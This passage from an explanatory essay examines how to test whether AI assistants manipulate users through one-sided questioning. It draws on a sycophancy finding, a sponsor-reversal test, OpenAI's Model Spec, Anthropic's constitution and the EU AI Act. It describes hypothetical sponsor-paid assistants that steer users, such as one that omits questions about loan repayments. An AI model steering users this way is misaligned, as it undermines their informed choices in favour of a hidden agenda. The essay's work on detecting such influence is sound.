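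People who discussed a policy with an AI tended to move in the same direction as people in the polls, while those who talked about travel did not. The six models differed only modestly. The polls on US policy had narrowed the gap between the parties, but the conversations with AI didn't. Kroner Dale and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, though they aren't sure.

They treat a zero or negative correlation with the polls as a warning sign, but they do not want developers to aim for a perfect match. They also acknowledge that an AI could move people in the right direction by presenting only one side. An assistant that only asks questions could do this easily. If deliberation made people more cautious about a policy, an assistant that asked only about the policy's risks would score well on the benchmark.

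The benchmark also depends on the assumption that deliberative polls change minds mainly through good influences, such as new information and reflection. That seems reasonable for a well-run poll on fossil fuel targets. The job decision has no such poll, because the answer depends on one woman's savings, family and temperament.

A balanced questionnaire is therefore the best main comparison for personal decisions. Researchers can publish the questions, and critics can say which ones they would change. It is imperfect because even balanced questions may draw attention to reasons that are easy to put into words, as Wilson's experiments suggested. Adding a small group that has no conversation would show how much the questionnaire itself influences people.

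### What would break the rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and the EU all have rules relevant to manipulation, but an assistant that only asks questions could break some of them much more easily than others.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version organized around five values. One of these is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

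In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the Spec's statement that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made.

By that standard, the assistant would fail if a mere mention of its sponsor changed the views users ended up with. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *sharing the latest model spec*, put this more directly, listing "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among the company's aims. However, the Spec describes intended behavior, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A failed test would show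 how far a model falls short of the Spec, but not that OpenAI meant the model to steer anyone.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more emphasis on character and virtue, as Mowshowitz notes. It tells Claude not to manipulate people or create false impressions through selective framing. It also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. These rules apply whether or not Claude succeeds, so if it deliberately asked five questions about risk to keep the user at the insurer, it would break them even if she took the new job. The direction of its questions is therefore more relevant here than the users' final ratings, though neither can establish what Claude was trying to do.

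Article 5 of the EU's AI Act sets a much higher bar. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, but only if the technique has the aim or effect of appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. The technique must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

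A 4-point difference in ratings would not establish any of this, because a rating is not a decision and a user who stays with a good insurance company may not have been harmed. A trial would come closer to the legal test if it used an assistant paid for by a lender that asked borrowers about everything they could buy and never about the repayments. If significantly more of these borrowers took loans they couldn't afford than in the neutral group, the researchers would have evidence of changed decisions and of harm. A court would still have to decide whether the choice of questions was a manipulative technique.

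### Shouldn't good questions change minds?

It might seem perverse to penalize an assistant because its questions change what people think. If the assistant asks whether the job offer is in writing and the user discovers that it isn't, she has a good reason to be less keen on the job. Kroner Dale and colleagues make a similar point about AI influence in general. Rewarding models for leaving users' views unchanged might produce models that prevent people from changing their minds when they want to.

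The reversal test doesn't penalize this kind of change. Suppose the software firm is close to bankruptcy, and both versions of the assistant ask about its finances. Users in both groups look into the finances, and the average rating for taking the job falls from 60 to 40 in each. The questions changed a lot of minds, but the two groups are no further apart than before, so the assistant passes.

Now suppose the version that the software firm pays for never asks about the firm's finances, and its users stay at 60. The test shows a gap of 20 points, and the paid version is at fault even though it didn't change its users' minds.

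The answer is less clear when the tester reverses the model's own opinion instead of its sponsor. An assistant may ask more about the risks of leaving because it has concluded from the facts that leaving is unwise, and a good human adviser who thought so would do the same. Pradhan and colleagues want a model to disclose when its own position is shaping its advice, but they don't claim that it should have no influence of its own.

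An assistant could give its reason for asking a question: "I think this move is risky, because the firm lost its biggest client in May. Do you know how it plans to replace that income?" The user could then check the claim about the client and ask for the case in favor of the move.
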